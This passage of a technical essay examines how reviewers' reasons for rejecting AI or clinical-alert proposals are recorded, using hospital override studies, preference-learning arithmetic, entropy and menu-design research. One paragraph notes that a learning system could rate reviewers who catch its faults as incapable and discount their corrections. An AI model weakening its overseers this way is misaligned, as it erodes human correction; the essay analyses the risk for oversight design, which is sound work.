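- β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ is how closely the clinician's choices follow the true values, where β₀ and β₁ are positive constants.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability.

If the two actions are equally good, a clinician prefers a′ 50% of the time. If a′ is better by 1 unit, a clinician with β = 1 prefers it 73% of the time, and one with β = 2 prefers it 88% of the time. Training finds the values of R that make the observed choices most likely, and gives more weight to the choices of capable clinicians.

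The weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call *suppression bias*, in which a system stops making correct but difficult recommendations because many of its users can't carry them out. In their example, the system rightly recommends starting a heart-failure drug, but 70% of clinicians have little experience with it (κ of about 0.2) and refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. If every clinician counts equally, the system learns to recommend referral. The weighting is supposed to let the capable 30% who accept the recommendation outweigh the rest.

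Even if the capable clinicians all score 1, their combined weight exceeds that of the other 70% only if β₁ is more than 2.5 times β₀, and the framework doesn't specify these constants. A deeper problem is that the formula treats low capability as randomness, which implies that even the least capable clinician should choose the better action at least half the time. A group that rejects a correct recommendation 70% of the time is biased in one direction, and the formula has no term for that bias.

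The system's method of estimating capability is especially awkward for AI oversight. It rates clinicians as capable when its current estimate of value predicts their choices well. A reviewer who keeps catching a fault that the system misses would therefore be rated incapable, and the system would discount the reviewer whose corrections are most useful. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and propose checking the trained model against patients' outcomes. That check is harder when a reviewer blocks an agent's email, because nobody observes what would have happened if it had been sent.

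The framework also infers the type of override, rather than asking for it, from what the clinician did instead, their past overrides and what their colleagues do. It uses reason codes, where available, as a "noisy label". Inference makes sense for capability, since few people will click "I don't know how to do this". But a reviewer can easily report that surgery is tomorrow, and behaviour is often ambiguous. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes someone who read an AI summary in a search engine for 42.6 seconds and then searched again. One version of an inference system inferred that the summary wasn't what the user wanted, but the user had reported that it was too wordy. The full version got this case right, though one case can't show how often either version fails.

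### How a system unlearns a good action

Suppose doctors have accepted a proposal 6 times and rejected it 4 times, and 3 of the rejections were for bad timing. With β set to 1, the Bradley-Terry estimate of the proposal's advantage over the alternative is the log-odds of acceptance, ln(acceptances/rejections). If every rejection counts as a preference for the alternative, the estimate is ln(6/4) = 0.41. Without the timing rejections, it is ln(6/1) = 1.79.

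Now suppose doctors have accepted a rival treatment 7 times out of 10, with every decision based on preference, so its score is ln(7/3) = 0.85. A system that proposes the highest-scoring treatment should keep proposing the original, which scores 1.79. But if the system counts the timing rejections, the original's score drops to 0.41 and the system switches to the rival. Doctors then no longer see the original proposal, so they can't accept it, and its score stays at 0.41.

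Singh and colleagues call this last step the no-self-correction problem. It is hard to notice because override rates may fall, making the system look healthy. They recommend occasionally bringing back low-ranked recommendations on test cases and tracking what the system has stopped recommending.

They give workflow overrides a weight of zero in training, which would prevent the mistake in this example but also waste information. If three proposals in ten arrive the day before surgery, the agent should learn to check the operating schedule. The system should leave timing rejections out of its estimate of whether a treatment is good and use them in a separate estimate of when to propose it.

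Excluding timing rejections is also risky, because a reviewer may pick "bad timing" as a polite way to disagree. If two of the three timing rejections were really doubts about the treatment, the correct figure is ln(6/3) = 0.69, and the rival should have won. This error is at least visible, because the proposal keeps coming back and doctors can keep rejecting it.

### Why people reject AI suggestions

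The figure of three timing rejections in ten is invented, and two studies from 2026 suggest that the real mix of reasons varies a lot between jobs. The first, *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026), examined an AI system that suggests the next step to customer-support staff. The researchers collected 9,370 rejected suggestions over four days and sorted them into seven groups by what the system had suggested and what the operator did instead. Annotators then read 100 cases from each group, and the researchers scaled up the results.

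The researchers estimate that the AI was wrong in 43.2% of rejections. In another 37.2%, the suggestion was acceptable but the operator preferred something else, such as softer wording or an optional check first. Limits of the software, such as its inability to read images, explained 6.9%, and the remaining 12.7% fit no stable pattern. The AI's errors also had different causes. The researchers think up to about 26% of all rejections may come from the way their software trimmed the conversation before it reached the model. Training the model to have better judgment wouldn't fix those, because the messages it needed would still be missing.

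*DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI research assistant that writes reports on scientific literature. Over five weeks, 19 computer scientists ticked the actions they wanted from lists of proposals, such as adding a section on datasets, and explained their choices. This produced 8,103 decisions. One language model drew up categories from the explanations, two researchers refined them, and another model assigned each explanation to a category. A researcher who checked a sample of these assignments agreed with 90% of them.

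Excluding test entries and explanations that praised the action leaves 2,283 reasons for leaving an action out. The most common were that the action would narrow the report too much (17%), covered an irrelevant topic (14%) or missed the user's purpose (13%). Only 3% called the action premature, and another 3% said it rested on a factual mistake. These people were customising a report and had no urgent decision to make, and leaving a box empty is a weaker act than stopping an order.

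Neither study has a category for illegal proposals, but that doesn't justify leaving "illegal" off a menu, because a rare reason can have the most important consequence. The timing figures can't be used as a standard correction either, because "not yet" was the reason for most overrides of the blood-pressure alert but for hardly any of the researchers' choices. Each system has to collect its own figures.

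Balepur and colleagues also found that users' explanations barely helped GPT-5 predict which actions they would select, which counts against asking for reasons at all. Given a user's past choices, GPT-5 scored 0.683 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which random guessing got 0.50 here and perfect prediction gets 1. Adding the user's explanations raised the score only to 0.684. If the sole aim is to predict what people will click, explanations may not be worth collecting. But nearly all the objections in this study were about what suited the user. Explanations have more to add when the same click could mean either "never do this" or "do this next week".

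### What it costs to confuse two reasons

Reviewers will sometimes record the wrong reason, and some mistakes do far more damage than others. The table gives the likely result of recording one reason in place of another, if the system responds to each reason as set out above. The estimates of damage are judgments, since none of these studies measured it.

| True objection | Recorded as | What happens next | Cost |
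|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal | Inappropriate | The agent avoids similar cases but may make the forbidden proposal elsewhere; nobody looks for past breaches | Very high |
| Illegal | Bad timing | The agent makes the forbidden proposal again | Very high |
| Inappropriate | Illegal | A rule blocks the action for people it would help | High, and hard to see |
| Bad timing | Illegal | A temporary problem becomes a permanent ban | High, and hard to see |
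| Bad timing | Inappropriate | The agent gradually unlearns a good action | Moderate, and hard to see |
| Inappropriate | Bad timing | A reviewer has to reject the same proposal again | Low if the reviewer notices |
| Wrong facts | Inappropriate | The agent learns a false lesson and the record stays wrong | Moderate to high |
| Wrong facts | Bad timing | The proposal returns with the same false facts | Moderate to high |

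If the system repeats a rejected proposal, the next reviewer may approve it. If hospital reviewers missed faults as often as the people in the study by Hossain and colleagues, a patient whose refusal of a drug was recorded as "bad timing" would have about an even chance of being given it anyway. That study didn't involve doctors, so the comparison only illustrates the danger.

Needless bans are harder to find because nobody sees the proposals they block, which is another reason to have someone confirm a rule before it becomes general. The confirmation can wait until after the rush, since the software has already blocked the order. A mistaken deferral usually needs no such check, but the next reviewer should see that someone rejected the proposal before, and why.

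### How far one rejection should reach

A rejection can apply to one action, to the whole case, or to every case like it. The reason should set the default scope, because a reviewer with ten seconds has no time to define which cases the rejection covers. "Bad timing" applies to one action until the timing condition is met, and "inappropriate" applies to cases that share the feature the reviewer objected to. "Wrong facts" applies to every proposal that relies on the false entry. "Illegal" applies to everything the rule covers, once someone has confirmed the rule.

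Even "inappropriate" may need to reach further in some settings. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, an AI agent that reviews programmers' code, and the developers' replies. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments. Among comments on how easy the code would be to maintain, they rejected 25.1% as invalid and 31.6% because the advice didn't match their coding practices. A project's practices apply throughout the project, so it makes sense for the agent to apply those rejections there too. A false alarm about one line of code says much less about the next line. (The study left out comments that got no reply, which were the great majority, so the rejection rate may not hold for all of them.)

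Software can easily guess the wrong rule from one correction. *TellOnce* (2026), which tries to make a coding agent apply a single correction to its later actions, compared a simulated user with five real researchers. The simulator recognised 95% of the occasions that called for a correction, but its feedback matched the researcher's preference in only 67% of them.

A single allergy entry can trigger alerts for many related drugs. At the hospital that Masud and colleagues studied, only 9.7% of allergy alerts concerned the drug named in the patient's allergy record. The rest, about nine times as many, fired because the prescribed drug belonged to the same class or allergen group. Some of those alerts may have been useful, but we can't tell from override rates, because prescribers overrode nearly 99% of the exact matches too.

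Preferences also go out of date. Five months after their first study, Balepur and colleagues asked 18 of the researchers to choose again for four of their old questions. The new choices predicted the old ones with a score of only 0.672. One person had wanted a definition of fall detection when the report was for an audience, but not when he was reading it himself. The system should therefore give a preference less weight over time unless reviewers confirm it, but keep a legal rule until someone with authority removes it.

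### Recording what the reviewer did instead

If reasons are so easy to confuse, a designer might record the reviewer's alternative and skip the reason. Suppose the doctor changes the proposed dose from 5 mg to 2.5 mg. The edit shows that the drug was roughly right, that the dose should be lower, and by how much. Singh and colleagues consider such modifications the most informative signal available. They also want the software to link each rejection to what the clinician does next for the same patient, which takes none of the clinician's time.

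The customer-support study supports recording alternatives, but shows that developers can misuse them. Borovkov and colleagues added 40,000 operators' corrections to 170,000 ordinary examples and trained their model to imitate both. Its accuracy on cases like the rejected ones rose from 14.88% to 25.72%, and it barely changed on ordinary cases. When they then trained the model to prefer each correction to the suggestion it replaced, accuracy fell by 6 to 7 percentage points, depending on the method. They suggest several causes, including that many of the rejected suggestions had been acceptable. A correction can be a good example to copy even if the original suggestion was acceptable, so they recommend graded labels or standard reason codes to distinguish bad suggestions from acceptable ones.

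Naming the problem can help even when the reviewer offers no alternative. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) planted errors in AI answers and gave the model simulated user replies. Without feedback, Gemini 3 Flash dealt with the error in 81.7% of cases on average. This rose to 84.9% when the reply was a bare "wrong", and to 90.9% when the reply named the problem without fixing it. The bare "wrong" made results worse in one of the four groups of cases.

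Recording the alternative also doesn't distinguish the three objections to apixaban, because in each case the doctor may order nothing today. The same is true of report.csv if the reviewer just blocks the email. So the software should log any alternative, which is usually enough to show why a reviewer edited a dose, and ask for a reason when the reviewer rejects the proposal outright.

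## How many reasons to offer: information gained against time spent

The rejection menu now has six options: illegal, inappropriate, bad timing, wrong facts, not mine to decide, and cannot tell. Each option takes time to read and gives reviewers another chance to choose wrongly, but it can also make the record more informative. A designer can roughly estimate both effects, and hospitals have already tried lists of very different lengths.

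### Ten lists of override reasons

Wright and colleagues counted all 3,096,348 drug-interaction alerts shown at their ten US sites during 2016. Users overrode 2,825,785 of them (91%) and gave a coded reason for 2,010,806 of the overrides (71%). Only two sites required a reason, and they supplied three quarters of the recorded reasons. One of them alone supplied 66%, so the totals mostly describe that site.

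The lists ranged from 3 to 100 options, with 177 in all. That total counts an option once for each site that offered it (though the study calls the options unique), so "Data error", offered at two sites, counts twice. At the eight sites where users could skip the question, the length of the list was a poor guide to how often they answered it.

| Options on the list | Overrides with a coded reason |
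|---|---|
| 3 | 8% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 6 | 17% |
| 6 | 18% |
| 6 | 27% |
| 7 | 44% |
| 9 | 81% |
| 100 | 12% |

The table can't show what a shorter list would have done at any one site, because the sites used different software and showed different alerts, and Wright and colleagues had no data on how the lists looked on the screen. The 12% at the site with 100 options is what one would expect if long lists put people off, but of the two sites with three options, one did worse and the other did best of all.

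Half of the options (89 of 177) had nothing to do with drug interactions. Users who saw a warning about two drugs could choose "Patient is NOT Pregnant" or "Clearance wrong due to wrong ht/length". Many sites used one list for every kind of medication alert, some because their software didn't allow separate lists. Users picked the irrelevant options 84,911 times, or 4.2% of all recorded reasons.

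That 4.2% is best treated as a minimum for wrong picks, because someone who clicks at random and lands on "Will monitor" leaves an entry that looks sensible. If half the options on a list are irrelevant and careless users click evenly across it, about as many careless picks will land on plausible options as on irrelevant ones. The minimum could be slightly lower, because a few of the 89 options could have been honest answers. For example, "Will cancel the NSAID" is a reasonable reply to a warning about an anti-inflammatory painkiller.

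### Measuring variety with entropy

Wright and colleagues sorted the options into twelve categories, and three of these covered 78% of the recorded reasons. A long list that people use so unevenly is less informative than its length suggests. *Entropy* measures this, by giving the average uncertainty about the next entry in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

H = Σ pᵢ · log₂(1/pᵢ)

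Here pᵢ is the share of entries in category i, and Σ is the sum over all categories. H is 0 if everyone picks the same reason, and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, if people use all n categories equally often. The last column of the table gives each category's contribution, calculated from the study's counts.

| Category | Sites offering it | Recorded reasons | Share | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 5 | 795,990 | 39.6% | 0.53 |
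| Not clinically significant | 9 | 411,782 | 20.5% | 0.47 |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 9 | 365,734 | 18.2% | 0.45 |
| Patient tolerated previously | 5 | 117,923 | 5.9% | 0.24 |
| Dose adjusted | 3 | 101,593 | 5.1% | 0.22 |
| Not related to drug interactions | 7 | 84,911 | 4.2% | 0.19 |
| Not the recipient's responsibility | 4 | 52,886 | 2.6% | 0.14 |
| Not ordering a medication | 2 | 51,570 | 2.6% | 0.14 |
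| Agreement, though overridden | 3 | 11,969 | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| See comments | 3 | 8,387 | 0.4% | 0.03 |
| Order is urgent | 4 | 5,220 | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| Error in data | 2 | 2,841 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Total | | 2,010,806 | 100% | 2.48 |

The entries averaged 2.48 bits, out of a maximum of 3.58 for twelve categories, so they were about as varied as if people had used between five and six categories equally. Keeping the three most popular categories and merging the other nine into one would still leave 1.92 bits, so telling those nine apart adds only 0.56 bits.

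Some of the variety comes from differences between the sites' menus rather than from the decisions. No category was available at all ten sites, and half the sites didn't offer the most popular one, so two doctors at different sites with the same reason may have had to record it differently. The average entropy within a site can't be higher than 2.48 bits and is probably lower.

### Why varied answers can be worthless

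A doctor who clicked at random across all twelve categories would produce 3.58 bits of entropy, more than the real doctors did. Entropy measures how varied the entries are, whether or not they are true. A designer needs to know how much the recorded reason reveals about the real one, which is their *mutual information*:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

X is the reviewer's true reason and Y is the recorded one. H(X) is the uncertainty about the true reason before anyone looks at the log, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

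Suppose illegal, inappropriate and badly timed proposals are equally common among rejections. The uncertainty before looking is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Reviewers pick the right reason 80% of the time and split their errors evenly between the other two. An entry of "bad timing" then has an 80% chance of being right and a 10% chance of standing for each of the others. The remaining uncertainty is

0.8 · log₂(1/0.8) + 2 · 0.1 · log₂(1/0.1) = 0.92 bits

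so the record carries 1.58 − 0.92 = 0.66 bits. That is well under half of the maximum, although four entries in five are correct.

If reviewers pick at random instead, the three true reasons remain equally likely whatever the entry, so the record gives no information about why they overrode the AI. Each reason makes up a third of the log in both cases. Someone who looked only at the totals couldn't tell careful reviewers from those picking at random.

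The same calculation shows that a shorter list can provide less information. Suppose rejections have six equally common causes. A menu with an option for each, used with 80% accuracy, carries 1.40 bits, compared with 0.66 bits for a menu that merges them into three pairs and is used with the same accuracy. The longer menu carries more information than this as long as its accuracy is above about 59%. Reviewers probably make more mistakes with six options than with three, but the ten-site data can't be used to estimate how many more, because nobody knows the doctors' true reasons.

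Mutual information also treats every confusion as equally bad. If 2% of rejections are for illegal proposals, separating them from the rest adds at most 0.14 bits, but an illegal proposal recorded as "bad timing" will be made again. "Error in data" contributed almost nothing to the entropy of the hospital record, although it is the entry most likely to get a patient's file corrected. Mutual information is therefore better for comparing wordings, or finding options that reviewers mix up, than for deciding which options to have.

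### The time it takes to choose

Designers who want short menus often cite the *Hick-Hyman law*, which relates the time a person takes to respond to the entropy of the possible signals:

T = a + b · H

T is the response time, a is a fixed time for noticing and responding, and b is the extra time per bit. With n equally likely signals, H is log₂ n, so doubling the number of signals always adds the same amount of time.

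*How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020) traces the law to experiments the psychologist William Hick published in 1952. One of ten lamps lit up every five seconds, and the participant pressed the matching Morse key. Hick was the only participant in the first experiment, after more than 8,000 practice trials. In the second, he and one other person made errors on purpose, and their response times followed the information they had actually transmitted, which is the mutual information between lamps and keys. (He got a slightly better fit with log₂(n + 1), where the extra 1 stands for the possibility that no lamp lights.) A year later, Ray Hyman varied how often each signal appeared and how predictable it was from the one before, and proposed that response time rises linearly with entropy.

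In Hick's experiments with lamps and keys, the slope was about 200 milliseconds per bit. Going from three options to six adds exactly one bit, or a fifth of a second at that rate. Liu and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments in which people selected a highlighted command on a screen, and found slopes of only 4 to 32 milliseconds per bit. Even at Hick's rate, the entire entropy term for six options is about half a second.

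Hick's law holds for simple tasks with roughly 1 to 4 bits of uncertainty, or 2 to 16 equally likely signals, so it is unsuitable for predicting how long a doctor needs to choose from a list of 100. Practice also reduces the time added per bit, which fell from 73 to 23 milliseconds after two months in one study. Most importantly, a lamp showed Hick's participants which key to press, whereas a reviewer who dislikes an order for a blood thinner has to work out whether the objection is to the drug or to the date. Liu and colleagues conclude that the law is largely irrelevant to interface design. For a rejection menu, its main use is to show that pressing the button takes little time compared with deciding on the reason.

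According to *Selection time for menu items*, a set of university course notes, beginners search a menu in time proportional to its length, while practised users remember roughly where items are and take nearly the same time whatever its length. If each reason's label has three words and people read four words a second, a reviewer new to the list would take 4.5 seconds to read six labels and 75 seconds to read 100. This estimate leaves out the time a reviewer spends hesitating between two labels that both seem true. Better wording might reduce that hesitation more than a shorter list would.

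### One list or two short steps

Liu and colleagues show that the Hick-Hyman law predicts slower choices when a long list is split into categories, contrary to popular design advice. For 32 items on one page, the predicted time is a + 5b, where a is the fixed time per choice and b is the time per bit. With four categories of eight items, the user chooses a category (2 bits) and then an item (3 bits), which takes 2a + 5b because the fixed time applies to both choices. Spreading the items over four pages at random takes even longer, 2.5a + 7.5b, because the user has to look through two and a half pages on average.

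The answer changes if people have to read the labels one by one. Let c be the reading time per label. Splitting a list into x groups of y options means reading x + y labels instead of xy, so it saves time when

c · (xy − x − y) > a

where a is now the fixed cost of a second screen. Dividing six options into two groups of three saves one label, or 0.75 seconds at the assumed reading speed, and the second screen may well take that long. Dividing twelve into three groups of four saves five labels, or 3.75 seconds. For 100 options in ten groups of ten, the saving is a full minute.

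Splitting a list of six reasons into a two-step menu may not save time, because the fixed time the second screen adds can cancel the small saving. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far in recommending always splitting items that fall into categories, on the grounds that real selection times grow faster than the logarithm of the number of items. Reviewers who use the menu all day soon stop reading it, and then the second screen only slows them down. A two-step menu also adds a new kind of error, because a reviewer who picks the wrong group has to go back to reach the right reason.

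Experiments on menus mostly favour broad, shallow ones. *Time Stress Effects on Two Menu Selection Systems* (Wallace, Anderson and Shneiderman, 1987) is the most relevant because it tested inexperienced users under time pressure. The pressure made them slower as well as less accurate, so they weren't simply trading accuracy for speed. They were faster and made fewer errors with the broad, shallow menu than with the narrow, deep one.

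Landauer and Nachbar (1985), in *Selection from Alphabetic and Numeric Menu Trees Using a Touch Screen*, found that the time per screen grew with the logarithm of the number of choices, which also favours breadth. Zaphiris, Shneiderman and Norman, in *Expandable indexes vs. sequential menus for searching hierarchies*, varied the depth of a 457-item web index from two levels to four, and people did better with fewer levels. But *Menu Structure and Ordering of Menu Selection* describes earlier findings as mixed and cites one experiment in which broader menus did better only if the items appeared in a consistent order.

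Participants in the experiments by Landauer and Nachbar and by Zaphiris and colleagues were looking for a target they already knew. A reviewer has to classify an objection first, which the experiments don't measure. They still support putting six options on one screen, because a reviewer who has classified the objection has to find the right button, and deep menus make that harder.

### Fixed positions, keys and the first option

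Practised reviewers can be fast only if the options stay in the same place. Software that moves the most popular reason to the top would save some searching at first, but reviewers would have to relearn the positions, and someone pressing from memory would record the wrong reason without noticing.

Number keys suit a fixed list. Pressing 3 for an option marked 3 is an obvious match between what the reviewer sees and does, and Liu and colleagues explain that such matches make the number of options matter less. The direct evidence on keys is old. *Selection Devices for User of an Electronic Encyclopedia* (Ostroff and Shneiderman, 1988) compared number keys, arrow keys, a mouse and a touch screen. The touch screen was the fastest and the participants' favourite, but also the least accurate. An encyclopedia reader who opens the wrong article sees the mistake at once, but a reviewer who selects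 the wrong rejection reason has already moved on, and the mistake goes into the log. Speed alone is therefore a bad way to choose the device, and it makes sense to keep "illegal" and "bad timing" on keys that are well apart, because confusing them is such a serious error.

If hurried users tend to pick the first item, as Wright and colleagues suspect, a fixed order will always favor whichever reason is listed first. The suspicion is plausible but untested, since their data didn't include the order of the options or whether users had to scroll. Shuffling the list for every rejection would spread the bias evenly across the reasons, but even experienced reviewers would then have to search the list each time.

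A better solution is to list the reasons in different orders for different reviewers and keep each reviewer's order fixed. Suppose "inappropriate" makes up 50% of the entries from reviewers who see it first and 35% from those who see it last. If the software assigned the orders at random and the two groups handle similar proposals, position probably explains much of the difference. The organisation can then correct its totals, although it still won't know which entries are wrong. This works best when reviewers have their own accounts and don't tell each other which number to press.

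### A time budget for recorded reasons

Whether ten seconds per reason is too long for a time-pressured reviewer depends mostly on how often they reject proposals. Suppose a reviewer handles 300 proposals an hour, or one every 12 seconds, and rejects 7% of them. Giving reasons for those 21 rejections, at 10 seconds each, takes 3.5 minutes of the hour. The average time left for judging each proposal falls from 12 seconds to 11.3.

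| Share of decisions that need a reason | Reasons per hour | Time at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 21 | 3.5 minutes |
| 16% | 48 | 8 minutes |
| 50% | 150 | 25 minutes |
| 91% | 273 | 45.5 minutes |

The second row uses the rejection rate from the earlier example of 100 proposals, and the last uses the override rate at the ten US sites. Doctors don't see 300 alerts an hour, but the last row helps to explain why hospital staff resent giving reasons, since they override nine alerts in ten and have to justify doing so. Where rejections are rare, the total time spent giving reasons is tolerable, so complaints about hospital prompts are weak evidence that reviewers of AI proposals will find the same question unbearable.

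The hourly average understates the delay when rejections come in bursts, which may happen if an agent misreads a file and bases a string of proposals on it. Giving reasons for ten rejections in a row would add 100 seconds, during which about eight new proposals would arrive. Letting the reviewer give one reason for the whole group would shorten this delay, as long as the reviewer has looked at each proposal in it.

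The other problem is that a reviewer who is behind may approve a proposal to avoid giving a reason for overriding it. Spending 10 seconds on a reason takes nearly as long as judging the next proposal, so this could happen even if the organisation can spare 3.5 minutes an hour. That is a good argument for getting the time well below 10 seconds. A practised reviewer who needs 2 seconds to choose from a familiar list of six would spend only 42 seconds an hour on reasons.

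By the reading estimate above, going from three options to six adds about 2.25 seconds per rejection for a beginner, or 47 seconds an hour, and almost no time for a practised reviewer. In the example with six equally common causes, it more than doubles the information in the record if reviewers stay as accurate. Offering 12 or 20 options is much harder to justify unless the system responds differently to each one, and the AHRQ taxonomy's 28 subdomains are far too many for one screen.

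### Closing codes for security alerts

Microsoft Sentinel, which security teams use to monitor their organisation's computers, has a list of about the right size. It groups related alerts into incidents, and an analyst who closes an incident has to choose one of five classifications, according to Microsoft's guide to managing incidents. "True positive" means the activity really is suspicious, while "benign positive" means it looks suspicious but the organisation expected it, as with a security test. Two codes cover false positives, one for a mistake in the alert's logic and one for bad data. The fifth, "undetermined", is for incidents the analyst can't classify. The analyst can then add a comment. This shows how much a short list can record, but analysts usually investigate an incident before closing it, so the list is weak evidence about decisions made in ten seconds.

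Before 2020, analysts could mark an incident as a true or false positive, or leave the field blank. Munoz (2020) announced Microsoft's five codes in *What's New* and said they would help customers tune their detection rules. The two kinds of false positive need different responses, as "wrong facts" and "inappropriate" do on a rejection menu. If the rule's logic is wrong, somebody has to rewrite it, but a sound rule that received bad data should stay as it is.

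Microsoft's software shows one flat list but stores two levels of detail. *IncidentClassification Struct* lists four possible verdicts (true positive, benign positive, false positive and undetermined), and a separate field holds the four explanations, such as inaccurate data. One click therefore records both the verdict and the explanation. A rejection menu could do the same, for example by offering "Too early" and "Too late" side by side and storing both under "bad timing".

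Some users seem to have found the labels unclear. In the comments under the announcement, one reader asked how incorrect logic differed from inaccurate data. Another asked whether the choice affected the software's behaviour or was only feedback, and which code to use for an action that already had a support ticket. A few comments can't show how often analysts choose wrongly, but they suggest that even five options need a line of explanation each. Reviewers should also know what each option will do, since someone who thinks a code is only feedback may choose it less carefully than someone who knows it will change a rule.

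Microsoft Defender uses a different scheme. Users classify an incident as a true positive, expected activity or a false positive, and in the first two cases they also choose a type of threat or activity. To save time, Defender applies the incident's classification to every alert inside it. This shortcut would help with a burst of rejections, but one wrong choice mislabels every alert in the group.

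Sentinel can also apply a reason to incidents that nobody has reviewed. Microsoft's instructions for false positives explain how an analyst can turn one incident into a rule that automatically closes similar ones with a preset reason. Five hundred entries of "incorrect alert logic" might therefore come from 500 investigations or from one analyst who looked at one incident and wrote a rule, so anyone who counts the codes should count automatic closures separately.

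## Recording the reason at the decision or afterwards

Suppose the doctor rejects the apixaban order because the patient has surgery tomorrow. The menu has an option for that, but the hospital still has to decide when to ask the doctor for the reason, or whether to ask at all. The hospital can learn the reason in four ways.

| Method | In the apixaban case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in the same step | The doctor picks "bad timing" while rejecting the order | It slows the rejection and invites careless picks |
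| Ask shortly afterwards | The order stops at once, and the software asks for the reason later in the shift | The doctor may forget the reason or never answer |
| Reconstruct the reason in a review | A pharmacist reads the chart weeks later and notices the surgery | The pharmacist finds a reason the doctor could have had, which may not be the one he did have |
| Infer the reason from behaviour | The software sees that the doctor ordered the drug after the operation | Different reasons can lead to the same behaviour |

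Hospitals usually ask for the reason in the same step as the override. Researchers who doubt the recorded reasons then compare them with patients' charts, which is the best available check on whether to trust a reason code.

### The case for asking at once

People who favour recording the reason at the moment of decision argue that later answers are worse because memory fades, knowing the outcome distorts recall, and the information available at the time is gone. Each claim is partly true.

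Memory can fade within seconds when earlier, similar material interferes with it. Peterson and Peterson (1959) showed people three consonants and then had them count backwards, and after 18 seconds they could recall only about one set in ten. Keppel and Underwood (1962) found hardly any forgetting on a person's first trial, but more on later trials, as the earlier letters interfered with the new ones. A reviewer who judges a proposal every 12 seconds has a similar problem, because dozens of similar proposals soon become hard to tell apart.

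Reasons should stay in memory longer than random consonants because they mean something, and the software can show the proposal again as a reminder. A reviewer who explains a rejection ten seconds later, with the proposal still on the screen, has probably forgotten very little. But a reviewer who rejects 21 proposals an hour and has to explain them all after an eight-hour shift will have 168 to explain and will be guessing at many. None of the hospital studies compared different delays, so they can't show what delay is too long.

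The evidence that outcomes distort recall is also good. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked students how likely various results were. When the students later recalled their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Similarly, a doctor who rejects apixaban and then learns that the patient had a stroke may remember a firmer objection than he had.

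Hindsight is a problem only once the reviewer knows the outcome. A reviewer who gives a reason within an hour of the decision usually won't know it yet. A reviewer who blocks an agent's email may never know it, because nobody sees what the email would have done. Hindsight is a bigger problem when investigators ask why a reviewer approved an action that went wrong.

The claim that context disappears is the weakest of the three. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, 80 of the overrides had the reason "other" and no explanation, and a pharmacist found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of them. Software for reviewing an agent's actions can preserve more context by saving exactly what was on the reviewer's screen, but it can't save what the surgeon told the doctor on the phone.

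A possible reason may also not be the prescriber's actual reason. In 47 of those 80 cases, the patient had been prescribed both drugs before, but the menu offered "Patient has already tolerated combination" and the prescribers didn't select it. Either they didn't bother to or they had a different reason, and the charts don't show which.

Together, these arguments support asking soon. They don't show that the reviewer has to answer before the rejection takes effect.

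### Can people report their own reasons?

Asking for a reason at the moment of decision helps only if people know why they decided as they did. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour and instead give an explanation that seems plausible. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

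Experiments on *choice blindness* strengthen the objection. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked them to pick the more attractive face. On some trials the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, then asked people to explain their choice. People noticed at most 26% of the swaps. In the other cases they justified a choice they hadn't made, and some pointed to features that only the rejected face had. They gave these explanations moments after choosing, so asking for a reason promptly doesn't guarantee a true answer. A reviewer might reject an order mainly because the previous three were bad, then pick "inappropriate" because it sounds sensible.

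Ericsson and Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), arguing that people can report thoughts they are currently attending to much better than they can theorise about what caused their behaviour. A doctor who has just read "surgery tomorrow" has such a thought to report, while the shoppers were choosing between stockings that didn't really differ. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the choice-blindness experiment with an interviewer who helped people relive the moment of choosing, and they then noticed most of the swaps. So the real reasons may sometimes be recoverable, but someone with ten seconds has no time for a guided interview.

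A better reply is that a reason code doesn't have to describe the reviewer's mind. If the patient has surgery tomorrow, "bad timing" correctly describes the order, even if the doctor rejected it out of irritation. The system should postpone the order whatever the doctor's motive, and a colleague can check the entry against the operating schedule. The same applies to codes for a patient's refusal or a heart tracing that belongs to someone else.

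This reply is less convincing for "inappropriate", which is often a judgment that nobody can look up. If the reviewer blames the patient's age for a rejection that was really caused by a run of bad proposals, the agent may learn to avoid a good treatment for older patients. A simple precaution would be to ask "What is wrong with this order?" instead of "Why did you reject it?", because the first question directs attention to the proposal. None of these experiments tested that wording on reviewers.

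### What people enter when alerts pile up

Busy people often give no reason at all, which is a bigger practical problem than poor self-knowledge. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two hospitals in Riyadh where users overrode 4,231,743 alerts between June 2015 and December 2017, or about 4,500 a day. Nearly 80% of all the alerts were about duplicate drugs. A doctor who combined several tablet strengths to make up one warfarin dose could set off several of these alerts at once.

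After each override, the software required the doctor to pick an entry from a menu and then offered a box for free text.

| Entry | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Physician Approved Override" | 1,835,154 | 43.4% |
| "No Overridden Reason Selected" | 1,594,313 | 37.7% |
| Eight other entries about who had reviewed or decided the matter | 756,674 | 17.9% |
| "Other" | 32,141 | 0.8% |
| Free text | 13,461 | 0.3% |

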